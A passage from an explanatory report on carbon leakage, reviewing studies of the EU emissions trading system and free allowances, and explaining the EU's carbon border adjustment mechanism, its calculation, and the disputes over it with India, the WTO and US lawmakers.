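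The type of model made an even larger difference. Computable general equilibrium models, which represent the whole economy and let prices and wages adjust, gave rates about 17 points lower than other models. The other models often cover only energy or a single heavy industry, where leakage is likely to be worst. This result is uncertain because some earlier reviews found the opposite.

The level of the carbon price had almost no effect on the forecast leakage rate. That rate is leakage as a proportion of the emissions cut at home, and a higher price may increase both, so the rate need not change much.

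Modellers also have to assume how readily customers switch between domestic and foreign versions of a product. If buyers treat Turkish and German steel as identical, a small difference in price shifts many orders from one to the other. In individual studies, estimated leakage rises when modellers assume easier switching, although Chen and colleagues could not detect this effect across all 25 studies. Most modellers also assume that capital stays in its own country, which rules out relocated investment.

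Chen and colleagues cite a 2015 forecast by Paroussos and co-authors that leakage through lost competitiveness would be 28% if Europe acted without China and 3% if China joined. On that forecast, leakage alone would be a strong reason to insist on China's participation.

### The first decade of measurements

Ex post studies use data from after the policy took effect. It is hard to establish what would have happened without the policy, because trade and investment change for many reasons.

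Cement and steel were obvious places to look for leakage, because producing them releases so much carbon. Branger, Quirion and Chevallier (2016), in *Carbon Leakage and Competitiveness of Cement and Steel Industries*, estimated how Europe's net imports of the two materials changed with demand at home, demand abroad and the carbon price during the carbon market's first two phases, from 2005 to 2012. Demand clearly affected trade, but the carbon price had no significant effect. They found no evidence of leakage in these industries, "at least in the short run". Their method could not show whether companies had begun planning their next plants outside Europe.

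Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied multinational companies, which already have plants in several regions and so can move production without building new ones. They used figures that companies had reported to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that collects emissions data for investors. Their sample covered 1,122 companies from 2007 to 2014, 261 of which had installations in the European system.

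They compared how Europe's share of each company's worldwide emissions changed in the two groups. Suppose a company emits 60 tonnes in Europe and 40 elsewhere. If it moves production that emits 10 of those tonnes out of Europe, the European share drops from 60% to 50%. The share would also drop to about 56% if the company cut 10 tonnes in Europe without moving any production, so a drop would not have proved leakage. But companies in the European system showed no sign of shifting emissions abroad, and the data ruled out a leakage rate above 14%.

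These companies also reduced their emissions outside Europe, as one would expect if they were using cleaner methods in all their plants. The result held for the energy-intensive and trade-exposed companies that the European Commission considered most likely to leave. But the figures cover only shifts within a company. If a German firm lost orders to an unrelated Chinese one, they would not include the increase in Chinese emissions.

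Other economists who studied these years mostly agreed. According to Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, Naegele and Zaklan found no increase in Europe's net imports because of the carbon price, measured either by value or by the carbon released in making them. In 2020 Stefano Verde surveyed the statistical studies of the European system and found no evidence of significant leakage or of widespread harm to the competitiveness of the firms it covered.

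#### Two results that point the other way

Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr studied the Kyoto Protocol rather than the carbon market. They compared trade between countries with and without Kyoto targets and found that those with targets imported about 8% more embodied carbon (the carbon released in making goods) from those without. The increase was clearest in industries such as metals, paper, cement and glass. This is probably the best-known evidence that leakage happens.

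A leakage rate divides the rise in emissions abroad by the cut at home, so the 8% is not a leakage rate. If producing a country's imports from places without targets released 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide before Kyoto, an 8% increase would add 4 million. That is a leakage rate of 10% if the country cut its own emissions by 40 million tonnes, but 50% if it cut them by only 8 million. The timing also makes it hard to attribute the increase to Kyoto, because China joined the World Trade Organization just before most of these countries ratified the protocol, and its exports would have surged anyway.

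Using data from 2000 to 2016, Böning, Di Nino and Folger (2023) found that the carbon market had cut emissions in the industries it covered by 2 to 2.5 percentage points a year. Over the same period, emissions from those industries outside the EU rose by more than the European cuts. Their European Central Bank working paper, *Benefits and costs of the ETS in the EU*, treated this divergence as evidence of considerable leakage.

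Their comparison is good evidence that European industry became cleaner than it would otherwise have been, but much weaker evidence that Europe caused the increase elsewhere. Most of that increase would have happened anyway, as with the growth that Senator Ford cited in 1997. China's steel output, for example, grew about sixfold between 2000 and 2016, mainly to supply Chinese construction and manufacturing.

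#### Pooling the studies

Chen and colleagues excluded studies with a serious risk of bias, then pooled the remaining ex post estimates in a meta-analysis. The pooled results cover trading systems in Europe, the United States, China and Japan.

| What the studies measured | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 | 3 |
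| Emissions moved between plants of the same company | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 | 4 |
| Electricity traded between American states | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 | 4 |
| Investment outside the regulated area | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 | 4 |

A positive number points towards leakage, but if the interval includes zero the effect could be due to chance. Investment, in the last row, is the only one of the four outcomes for which the pooled evidence is statistically clear. The numbers are not leakage rates and the rows use different units, so they don't show that investment leaked 36 times as much as trade.

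Electricity generation can move across a border more easily than steel production, because a state that prices carbon can import power over existing lines from a plant in a neighboring state, with no shipping and no new factory. The pooled effect is uncertain, but Chen and colleagues found a small, statistically significant increase in coal-fired generation outside the regulated states, and in one model California's leakage rate was 45%.

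The underlying studies give less cause for alarm than the investment result suggests. In Germany, Koch and Basse Mama found that the carbon market encouraged investment abroad only among a small group of companies with relatively little fixed capital. The news service Clean Energy Wire quoted Koch as saying that the effect was especially small in energy-intensive industries, because moving a plant with high capital costs is so expensive. The companies most able to leave Germany were therefore generally not the ones responsible for most of the emissions. In Italy, another study found a small increase in new foreign subsidiaries and a larger increase in production at existing ones.

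Studies from China provide stronger evidence of leakage. Several Chinese cities and provinces began trial carbon markets in 2013 and 2014, with prices averaging about $5 a tonne. Within three or four years, companies in these markets were investing more in other parts of China and abroad, and some were moving emissions to sister companies outside the scheme. The results may differ from Europe's because it is easier to move to the next province than to another continent. Still, this evidence weakens the argument that low carbon prices never cause leakage.

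### Newer studies and higher prices

Economists who used more recent or more detailed data have found leakage more often. In the OECD study *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*, Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2024) examined aluminium, cement and steel plants in 140 countries. Between January 2015 and December 2021, the plants' average carbon price rose from $1.40 to $11 a tonne. Each additional dollar reduced the emissions of cement and steel plants by 1.3%, and leakage through trade offset around 13% of the reductions.

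That 13% is an actual leakage rate, so it is one of the few measurements that can be compared with the model forecasts. It is a rough calculation, covers only trade, and describes the whole world rather than Europe. Still, it is just below the 14% upper limit that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found for leakage within companies, so the two results are compatible.

The most detailed new evidence comes from French customs records. *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes* (Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean, 2025) studies the manufacturers that buy steel, cement, glass and chemicals, rather than the companies that make them. It compares each firm's imports of goods covered by Europe's carbon market with its imports of other goods from the same countries. This removes the effect of anything that influences all imports from a country, such as a change in the exchange rate.

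By their estimate, the carbon market raised the share of covered goods that the average French manufacturer imported from outside the EU from 29.7% in 2004 to 34% in 2019. Some of the increase came from firms that found new suppliers. The probability that a firm imported a covered product from a given country outside the system rose from 10.5% to about 14%.

In *What Can Undermine a Carbon Tax?* (2026), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's blog Liberty Street Economics, the same economists concluded that firms' switching "simply shifts" where high-emission goods come from. Their own simulation suggests a smaller effect. With a carbon price of €100 a tonne, French firms bought more from outside the system, but the emissions from making all their inputs still fell by 0.42%. The simulation covers only France and cannot show what happens to global emissions.

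The timing of the French result is also puzzling, because the effect became statistically significant in 2013, when an allowance cost about €5. That low price is reason to suspect that something else contributed to the shift, although free allocation became less generous that year and firms may have expected higher prices later.

Other recent studies found leakage in particular places or for limited periods:

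- Kuusi and Wang (2022), in *Trade Flows, Carbon Leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*, found some leakage once they took account of the carbon intensity of traded goods. Chen and colleagues describe the effect as small.
- Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024), in *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*, found that when multinationals faced higher carbon prices in Europe, the emissions of their African subsidiaries rose. The companies also invested less in Europe, while their worldwide investment stayed the same.
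- Wang (2025), in *Carbon Leakage through Supply Chain Adjustments*, studied unexpected changes in European carbon policy. The share of inputs that European industries bought from eight emerging economies, including China and India, rose by about 0.2 percentage points after two years and then returned to its earlier level.

The African result and the earlier finding on multinationals may both be right, even though they appear to conflict. Africa has only a small part of the world's heavy industry, so a rise there could easily go unnoticed in a company's global total. However, Wang found about the same response in industries that emit little carbon as in those that emit a lot, even though leakage should be concentrated in the high-emitting industries.

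Even these studies provide little evidence about the effects of carbon prices around €80, because the French and emerging-economy data end in 2019 and the OECD data end in 2021. Researchers studying later years will have to separate the effect of carbon prices from that of natural gas prices, which rose sharply in Europe when Russia cut supplies in 2021 and 2022.

Investors already expect the carbon market to cost companies more. In *Climate policy is costly for firms*, a research brief from Germany's central bank, Shi, Zhang and Meinerding (2026) looked at share prices around 13 December 2022, when EU negotiators agreed on a border charge and were close to agreeing to end free allowances. The shares of companies that received free allowances fell by about one percentage point. This is evidence of cost rather than leakage, because losing a subsidy would reduce a company's share price even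 if it moved no jobs.

Emissions figures are no easier to interpret. Silva (2026), in *EU industrial emissions fall as Commission outlines proposed CBAM extension*, reported that emissions from industrial installations in the carbon market fell by 3.3% in 2025, with steel, cement and chemicals among the main contributors. Steel emissions would fall if producers adopted cleaner methods, but also if they lost customers.

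### What low prices and free allowances conceal

European industry did not leave in large numbers, but for most of the period it had little reason to. Carbon prices were low, and companies exposed to foreign competition received most of their allowances through free allocation.

A hypothetical steel mill shows how much difference this makes. The mill emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and may receive free allowances for 1.8 of those 2 tonnes. The table shows its carbon cost per tonne of steel. A tonne usually sells for several hundred euros.

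| | Allowance price €6 | Allowance price €80 |
|---|---|---|
| With free allowances | €1.20 | €16 |
| Without free allowances | €12 | €160 |

The early studies mostly cover companies in the position of the top left cell, where hardly anyone would close a steel mill over a cost of €1.20. The senators of 1997 worried about something closer to the bottom right cell, and no large European industry that competes with imports has yet been in that position for long.

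Free allowances still give the mill a reason to cut emissions, because it can sell any it doesn't need. They also give it a reason to stay in Europe, because a plant that closes stops receiving them. So the lack of leakage might mean carbon pricing does little harm to industry, or that the protection worked. The German Environment Agency's *Approaches to Carbon Leakage in Carbon Pricing Policies* (2025) says low prices and protective measures can explain why studies found so little leakage, and expects the risk to grow as prices rise and free allocation shrinks.

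Even then, industry may not leave in large numbers. A steelworks or cement kiln is expensive to replace, and its owner has to consider transport, skilled workers, energy prices and distance from customers as well as the carbon price. Companies that expect a high carbon price also have time to invest in cleaner production, which they might not do if governments promised to protect them permanently.

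The ex post studies also cannot capture leakage through world fuel prices, because they compare firms, industries or trade flows, and fuel prices affect everyone at once. Total leakage could therefore be higher than the 13% measured through trade. Neither free allocation nor keeping every factory in Europe would reduce leakage through fuel prices.

### What the protection cost

Free allocation does not in itself raise Europe's emissions, because the cap stays the same whoever receives the allowances. Its main cost is the money that governments could have raised by selling them.

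The European Commission reports that in 2024 free allowances equalled nearly half the emissions of the power stations and factories in the system. Those emissions were about a billion tonnes, and an allowance cost around €65, so the free ones were worth roughly €30 billion. Clean Air Task Force's *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026) also values free allocation at tens of billions of euros a year. For comparison, the Brussels think tank Bruegel puts governments' total revenue from selling allowances since 2013 at just over €245 billion, or roughly €20 billion a year.

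Some of this money went to companies for costs they had not paid. A company that uses a free allowance gives up the chance to sell it, so where competition permits, it will raise its prices as though it had bought the allowance. Power companies did this in the early years and made large windfall profits. A steelmaker with many foreign competitors is less able to raise its prices, which is why it needs protection.

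Much of the rest went to companies that were unlikely to leave. If two factories each receive €10 million in free allowances, one might shut down without them while the other would stay anyway. Giving the second factory's €10 million to a third that is close to leaving would save more jobs at the same cost. Martin, Muûls and colleagues applied this reasoning to the EU's rules in *Industry compensation under relocation risk* and estimated that the rules would overcompensate industry by about €6.7 billion a year. Better targeting could have reduced the risk of job losses by two thirds without increasing total compensation.

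The same group of economists had surveyed about 800 manufacturers in six European countries. Companies in the carbon market were more likely than others to say that future carbon prices might lead them to cut their European operations, by up to 10%. Managers have an interest in saying this when governments are deciding who should receive free allowances, but even so, few threatened to close.

Protection also slows the shift to cleaner products. If the price of cement does not include the cost of its emissions, builders have less reason to use it sparingly or to choose timber. The German Environment Agency adds that a country cannot reach net zero emissions while exempting some of its largest emitters. Even so, by the agency's count, 32 of the world's 36 emissions trading systems use free allocation.

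### Protection before evidence

European governments decided to protect industry before they could know whether it would leave. When they agreed on the carbon market in 2003, they required that companies receive at least 95% of allowances free during the first three years. They did this partly to prevent leakage and partly to make the policy acceptable to companies that might otherwise have fought it.

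In 2009 governments decided that most power companies would have to buy their allowances from 2013, but that industries at risk of leakage would still get free allowances. To decide which industries qualified, officials estimated their carbon costs at a price of €30 a tonne. The actual price averaged less than €5 in 2013, when the rules took effect. An industry could also qualify by trading heavily with countries outside the EU, even if it emitted very little carbon. The resulting list covered nearly all of Europe's industrial emissions.

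These rules counted trade with every country outside the EU, so competition from an American or Turkish factory mattered as much as competition from a Chinese one. This suggests that European governments feared cost rather than relative gains.

The policy did not change much, even though most studies of the European system had found little or no leakage by 2018. That year, EU legislators wrote in a directive that experience "has confirmed that sectors and subsectors are at risk of carbon leakage" (quoted in Dechezleprêtre and colleagues). The legislators could fairly have argued that it was better to protect too many companies than too few, because a closed steelworks rarely reopens. That is a good reason to insure against leakage, but not to pay to protect companies that were never likely to leave.

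The EU has begun to withdraw the protection. Between 2026 and 2034, a charge on imports will gradually replace free allowances for the goods it covers (European Parliament, *Carbon leakage*). Companies that had paid little for carbon are therefore starting to face serious costs, and their governments have objected (Euronews, *Five EU states push Brussels to ease carbon costs for industry*, September 2026). Also in September, Neder, writing for the campaign group Sandbag, complained in *EU ETS amendments* (2026) that the Commission and the member of the European Parliament leading work on the reform both wanted to increase free allocation.

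In November 2026 negotiators for EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to give industries at risk of leakage about 121 million additional free allowances between 2026 and 2030, worth about €8.5 billion at €70 each. The Brussels Times reported the deal in *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026).

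## Europe's border carbon charge

Free allowances keep European factories competitive by sparing them most of the carbon price. A border carbon charge makes importers pay for the emissions released in making their goods, so that a German steel mill can pay the full carbon price and still compete at home with an Indian one. The EU adopted its version, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), in May 2023. Importers began reporting emissions that October and have owed the charge on goods imported since 1 January 2026. According to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026), the aim is for foreign producers to face the same carbon costs as EU producers when they sell in the EU.

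### How importers count and pay for emissions

The charge applies to steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, as listed in Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). Goods from Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland are exempt because factories there are already in Europe's carbon market or one linked to it. Small importers are also exempt, under a threshold of 50 tonnes per importer a year that legislators agreed in 2025 (European Outdoor Group, *Parliament And Council Strike a Deal on Omnibus CBAM Simplification*). The threshold frees 90% of importers, but the charge still covers 99% of the emissions, according to the European Parliament's *CBAM*.

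An importer must calculate the embedded emissions, meaning those released in making the goods and certain input materials. The count includes emissions from generating the electricity the factory used for cement and fertilisers, but not for steel and aluminium. This exclusion matters a great deal for aluminium, because most of the emissions caused by a smelter running on coal power occur at the power station.

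Importers can use a factory's actual emissions if an independent verifier has checked them. Otherwise they must use default values, which the EU sets for each product and country. The Luxembourg government guide *CBAM certificates and price* explains that the default values include a mark-up to encourage companies to supply real figures.

Importers buy one certificate for each tonne of emissions that the charge covers. The certificate price is a weighted average of the auction prices of European allowances, according to the European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates*. For 2026 the Commission calculates one price per quarter. It was €75.36 for the first quarter and €75.28 for the second, according to EUROMETAL's *European Commission announces Q2 2026 CBAM certificate price*. Crane (2026), in *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*, put the third-quarter price at €82.32.

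No importer has paid the charge yet. Certificates for 2026 imports go on sale on 1 February 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). Importers must declare their 2026 emissions and hand in the certificates by 30 September 2027. The penalty for handing in too few is €100 a tonne, adjusted for inflation (Mondaq, *Carbon border adjustment mechanism CBAM first release of CBAM certificate price*).

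### The charge on one tonne of steel

EUROMETAL's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component*, published by the association of European steel distributors, gives a formula for the charge, which in symbols is

charge = (E − B × f) × P − C

where E is the embedded emissions in a tonne of steel, P is the certificate price and C is any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad. The term B × f is there because European mills still get free allowances. B is the benchmark, the emissions per tonne of steel for which a mill could once get allowances free, and f is the share of it that remains. Without this term, importers would pay for emissions that their European competitors were allowed free of charge.

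Suppose the imported steel comes from a mill that, like the European one in the earlier example, emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. The benchmark is 1.8 tonnes, the certificate price stays at €80, and the mill has paid no carbon price at home. The values of f below come from the timetable in the 2023 law.

| Year | Share of free allocation left (f) | Emissions the importer pays for | Charge per tonne of steel |
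|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | 0.245 tonnes | €20 |
| 2028 | 90% | 0.38 tonnes | €30 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | 1.073 tonnes | €86 |
| 2032 | 26.5% | 1.523 tonnes | €122 |
| 2034 | 0% | 2 tonnes | €160 |

The European mill would pay the same amount each year for its own emissions. The charge is small at first because European steelmakers still get many free allowances, and most of the increase comes after 2028. If legislators gave these steelmakers more free allowances, they would have to reduce the charge on imports or stop claiming that imports and European steel are charged the same.

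Errors in counting emissions matter most in the early years. The mark-up on default values for steel is 10% in 2026. If it raises estimated emissions from 2 tonnes to 2.2, the deduction for free allocation stays the same, so the importer pays for 0.445 tonnes instead of 0.245. A 10% overestimate therefore raises the charge by more than 80%, from about €20 to €36.

The deduction for foreign carbon prices, C, follows rules that the Commission issued in November 2026. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) reports that importers can deduct only what the producer actually paid, after subtracting free allowances, refunds and other compensation. If the mill's government charges €10 a tonne but gives it free allowances for 1.6 of its 2 tonnes, the mill has paid €4, so the 2026 charge falls from about €20 to €16.

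### Which leaks remain

Within the EU market, the charge removes much of the incentive to replace European steel with imports, or to build a new furnace just outside the EU and ship the steel back in. It does nothing about leakage through world fuel prices.

The border charge also does not help European exporters. A German mill selling steel in Egypt may have to pay €160 a tonne for its emissions by 2034, while a competitor from outside Europe pays little or nothing. Free allowances used to protect the mill's exports as well as its sales at home. The EU could refund the carbon cost when steel leaves Europe, but world trade rules prohibit export subsidies, and a refund might count as one. In 2025 the Commission was still studying the problem, according to EcoPolitic's *The European Parliament and the Council of the EU have agreed*. The Commission has since proposed a Temporary Decarbonisation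 Fund, which would repay part of the carbon costs of producers who remain at risk.

Another gap is in products made from the materials the charge covers. If imported steel carries the charge but imported steel shelving does not, a European shelf-maker pays more for steel than a foreign competitor, and production may move abroad along with its emissions. On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the Council and Parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 products made largely of steel or aluminium from the start of 2028. Both institutions must still formally adopt the change.

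EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) gives the criteria for choosing the products. Carbon must account for at least 5% of a product's cost, imports must make up at least 10% of its EU market, and its production must emit at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At the full charge of €160, a machine that costs €3,000 and contains a tonne of the steel in the table would just pass the first test. A €25,000 car with the same amount of steel would fall far short. The value of the imports covered should rise from €111 billion a year to €265 billion.

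Foreign companies can also divert their cleaner output to Europe, which is known as resource shuffling. A company might have two mills that each make a million tonnes of steel a year, an old one that emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and a new one that emits 0.5. Before the charge, it sells Europe half of each mill's steel, and these exports embed 1.25 million tonnes of emissions. After the charge begins, the company sends Europe only the new mill's steel and sells the old mill's steel in Asia. The emissions embedded in Europe's imports fall to 0.5 million tonnes, but the two mills together still emit 2.5 million.

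The December agreement strengthens the Commission's powers against this practice, but it is hard to stop without punishing companies that have really become cleaner. In *CBAM turns inward*, a commentary from the European think tank ECDPM, Moreschi and Medinilla warn that criteria based on a whole country's risk could limit the use of actual emissions data. If every mill in a country had to use the same default value, shuffling would no longer lower the charge, but neither would investing in a cleaner furnace.

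Negotiators also agreed on an "emergency brake" that could suspend the charge. Parliament had voted against the brake in September. According to an analyst quoted in *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension* (Silva, 2026), prices would have to stay 62% above the previous five years' average import price for six months, and the suspension could last no more than one year in ten. Steel that normally costs €600 a tonne would have to reach €972. These conditions make the brake unlikely to be used often, but a company deciding where to build a plant will have to allow for a possible suspension.

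### Who in Europe wanted it

The dispute over the extension was largely between European industries. Steelmakers and steel distributors lobbied for the extension. According to Silva, makers of cars, car parts, farm machinery and municipal equipment called for a slower introduction, because missing emissions data would force them to rely on default values and overpay. Among governments, Agence Europe's *Political agreement in principle in EU Council on extending CBAM* reports that four countries did not support the Council's position in June 2026. Romania, Latvia and Greece were among those worried about fertiliser prices, while Italy wanted to cover more products.

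These arguments are about who in Europe pays. Like the rules on free allocation, the charge suggests more worry about cost and leakage than about China's relative gains. Importers owe as much on a tonne of steel from Britain, a military ally of most EU members, as on an equally dirty tonne from China.

### Forecasts of its effect

The charge is so new that estimates of its effect still come from studies done before it took effect. Christoph Böhringer, Edward Balistreri and Thomas Rutherford compared 12 economic models in 2012 and found that border charges reduced the average leakage rate from 12% to 8%. In a 2014 review of 25 studies, Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion found a larger fall, from an average of 14% to 6%. Both studies concern border charges in general, and many of the models used wider coverage than the EU has chosen.

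UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, modelled the EU's plan in 2021. It estimated that, with a carbon price of $44 a tonne, the border charge would reduce leakage from 13.3% to 5.2%. Global carbon dioxide emissions would fall by only about 0.1%. Developing countries' exports in the affected industries would fall by 1.4%, and their incomes by $5.9 billion, while incomes in developed countries would rise by $2.5 billion.

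If these forecasts are about right, the charge should prevent between a third and two thirds of the leakage, which was modest to begin with. Its larger benefit for the climate may be political, because European governments would have found it much harder to withdraw free allowances without offering industry some other protection. The UNCTAD figures also help explain why developing countries object. Their losses are small relative to the world economy, but they fall on countries that did little to cause climate change, while richer countries gain.

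### A reward for foreign carbon prices

The EU's measure is milder than the Montreal Protocol's import bans because it charges for imports instead of banning them, and a factory can reduce the charge by becoming cleaner even if its government does nothing. But it goes further by covering the pollution released in making goods, which Montreal's parties never managed to do. The EU therefore needs emissions data from individual factories around the world.

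The deduction gives foreign governments a reason to adopt a carbon price, because they can then collect money that would otherwise go to Europe, but that money may be a small share of what the carbon price raises. For example, a hypothetical country makes 10 million tonnes of steel a year, emitting 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and sells 1 million tonnes to the EU. At the full charge of €160 per tonne of steel, importers pay the EU €160 million. If the country's government charges all its steelmakers €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide, with no free allowances, it collects €1.6 billion. Only €160 million of that would otherwise have gone to Europe. The other €1.44 billion is a new cost to the country's steelmakers and their customers, although the government can spend it at home.

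Haas reports that a foreign carbon price qualifies under the Commission's rules only if it applies both to goods sold at home and to exports, so a country cannot take the cheaper option of charging only the steel it sends to Europe. The incentive to price carbon is therefore stronger for countries that sell more of their output to Europe. It will grow if more countries introduce border charges. Britain plans to start its own in 2027, although Silva (2026), in *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027*, found that the illustrative rates were significantly lower than the EU's.

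Several governments have adopted or extended carbon prices since the EU announced its plans. Moreschi and Medinilla describe a "spillover effect" in countries including Türkiye, Brazil and China. Brazil passed a law to create an emissions trading system in December 2024. In March 2025 China extended its national system, which had covered only power stations, to steel, cement and aluminium, all of which are subject to the border charge. Türkiye passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for emissions trading.

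Türkiye is the most convincing case. It exports the second-largest tonnage of covered goods to the EU, according to *AB karbon faturasını artırdı* (Oral, 2026), so it can keep a lot of money at home by charging for carbon itself. China is less convincing. Its government had planned for years to add heavy industry to its carbon market, and most Chinese steel stays in China. The border charge may have affected the timing and the choice of industries more than the decision to expand the market.

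The Commission's November rules recognise the carbon pricing systems of Turkey, China, India, South Korea, Britain and others. But recognition is worth little to a country that gives its factories nearly all their allowances free, as China has done so far. As importers begin to claim deductions in 2027, it will become clearer whether the charge has led other countries to make polluters pay or only to set up the institutions for doing so.

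### India's objections and the legal challenge

Unlike the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the EU decided on its own to impose its trade measure, and the revenue goes to European budgets instead of a fund for poorer countries. India, China, Brazil and South Africa have repeatedly protested against such unilateral measures in the climate talks.

India's main argument is the one developing countries made at Berlin in 1995, that a country's obligations should depend on its responsibility for climate change and its means. Indian emissions per person are roughly a third of the EU's, and India's own carbon trading scheme allows industry's total emissions to grow. Yet once the charge applies in full, a tonne of emissions from making steel for export to the EU will cost as much as a tonne emitted by a German mill. In India's view, Europe is using its market to impose a burden that poorer countries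 never accepted by treaty. The charge has no exemption even for the least developed countries.

Developing countries also suspect protectionism. Carrying out the European threat raises revenue for the EU and shelters its industry, which makes the threat even more credible than the Montreal Protocol's was but also makes foreign governments doubt that the motive is the climate. Moreschi and Medinilla think the suspicion has become more justified, because European competitiveness now dominates the debate about revising the charge and developing countries remain "an afterthought".

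European officials reply that the charge applies to products rather than countries, and that importers pay no more than European producers do. Exempting poor countries would encourage companies to route their most polluting goods through them, and treating countries differently could break world trade rules. At the 2025 climate conference, Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, denied that the charge was a unilateral trade measure.

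These replies answer the accusation of discrimination better than the accusation of unfairness. Two companies can pay the same price for a tonne of carbon while their countries bear very unequal burdens, as the UNCTAD estimates suggest. The EU could reduce this inequality without causing new leakage by returning the revenue to poorer countries for cleaner industry, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund did. It has promised to support the least developed countries but has not set aside a fixed share of the revenue for them.

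Russia brought the first formal legal challenge in May 2025, when it requested consultations with the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO principles at issue bar a member from treating one member's goods worse than another's, or imported goods worse than its own. The EU can defend the deduction and the adjustment for free allocation as ways of equalising costs. If a panel still found a breach, the EU could invoke an exception for measures that conserve natural resources or protect health, as long as it applied them without arbitrary discrimination. A final ruling may never come, because the losing party can appeal to the WTO's appeal body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019.

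Governments have bargained over the charge too. In August 2025 the EU promised the United States, in a joint statement on trade, to work on "additional flexibilities" in applying it. When the EU and India concluded trade negotiations in January 2026, India did not win an exemption, but the EU assured it that it would receive any flexibility granted to others. The revision of the law explicitly limits exemptions through trade agreements, according to Moreschi and Medinilla.

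### What the climate conferences decided

Under Article 3.5 of the climate convention, measures against climate change, including unilateral ones, should not be a means of "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or a disguised restriction on international trade". India thinks the EU's charge breaks this rule, while the EU thinks a charge that treats all producers alike complies with it.

At the COP30 climate conference in Belém in November 2025, developing countries sought a separate agenda item on unilateral trade measures. They did not get one, and the parties neither condemned nor approved the EU's charge. The main decision did repeat the words of Article 3.5 and arrange three dialogues on trade and climate, at the mid-year talks in 2026, 2027 and 2028.

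Opposition to the charge was growing before COP31, according to Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026). But the conference, which ended in Antalya on 22 November 2026, produced no new decision on the subject. Governments failed to agree on an overall decision or in the talks on "response measures", where countries discuss how climate policies affect other countries' economies.

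The talks collapsed mainly over fossil fuels, not the border charge. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. They report that many developing countries were willing to accept the final text even though they found it weak on measures such as the EU's charge. Their publisher, Third World Network, campaigns on behalf of developing countries. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) also attributes the collapse to fossil fuels, but describes a small group blocking any language on them and a majority refusing a text without it.

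### American proposals since 2009

A border charge was part of the most serious American attempt to limit emissions. In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed the American Clean Energy and Security Act, known as Waxman-Markey after its sponsors, by 219 votes to 212. The bill would have created a national emissions trading system, with free allowances for industries exposed to foreign competition. From 2020 it could also have required importers to buy allowances for goods from countries without comparable policies. Goods from the least developed countries and very small emitters would have been exempt.

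President Obama supported the bill but warned that the import provision could send a protectionist signal during a recession. But in August 2009 ten Democratic senators, mostly from industrial states, wrote to him that a climate bill needed a border measure to keep American manufacturing from moving abroad. If they meant it, their objection was about competitiveness and leakage, and a charge on imports could have satisfied it. Senate leaders gave up on climate legislation in July 2010 without a vote, so nobody found out how many of the ten would have supported a bill with such a measure.

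Later proposals differ mainly in what American companies would pay:

- The Clean Competition Act, which the Democratic senator Sheldon Whitehouse introduced in 2022, would charge both American and foreign producers, initially $55 a ton, for emissions above the American average for their industry.
- The Foreign Pollution Fee Act, which the Republican senator Bill Cassidy introduced in 2023 and again with Lindsey Graham in 2025, would charge imports that are more polluting than American goods and charge American producers nothing. Partner countries could negotiate better terms.
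- The PROVE IT Act, from the Democrat Chris Coons and the Republican Kevin Cramer, would only require the government to measure the emissions behind American and foreign goods. A Senate committee approved it in January 2024.

Cassidy's proposal cannot remedy carbon leakage, because without a domestic carbon price or cap there are no American cuts for higher emissions abroad to offset. He has defended it partly as a response to China, arguing that lax environmental rules help China attract industry and that industrial strength helps it build up its military. No senator made that connection in the Byrd-Hagel debate of 1997. Together with the proposal's better terms for partners, this argument is among the clearest signs of concern about relative gains in American climate policy. But that concern is hard to separate from ordinary protectionism, since a fee on foreign steel and chemicals would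 also benefit manufacturers in Cassidy's home state of Louisiana.

None of these bills has become law. Any still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

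## Paris and shipping: agreements that exempted no major power

Since Kyoto, governments have negotiated two climate agreements that include China, and the United States has left one and helped to block the other. China's exemption may therefore not fully explain why the United States stayed out of Kyoto. The Paris Agreement of 2015 asks every country for a pledge but lets each choose its own, and the United States has joined and left it twice. The agreement it helped to block is a plan from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, to charge ships for their emissions at the same rates whatever flag they fly.

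### From Durban to the American and Chinese targets

At the Durban climate conference in December 2011, governments decided to negotiate a new agreement by 2015. It would cover the years after 2020 and be "applicable to all Parties". The American think tank C2ES (2011) noted that their decision did not mention "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle behind Kyoto's exemption. Diplomats told the Third World Network that the United States had been "especially adamant" about leaving out such principles (*Durban Update No. 25*, 2011). Delegates settled on the words "an agreed outcome with legal force", which implied that the agreement would be binding but did not require it to be.

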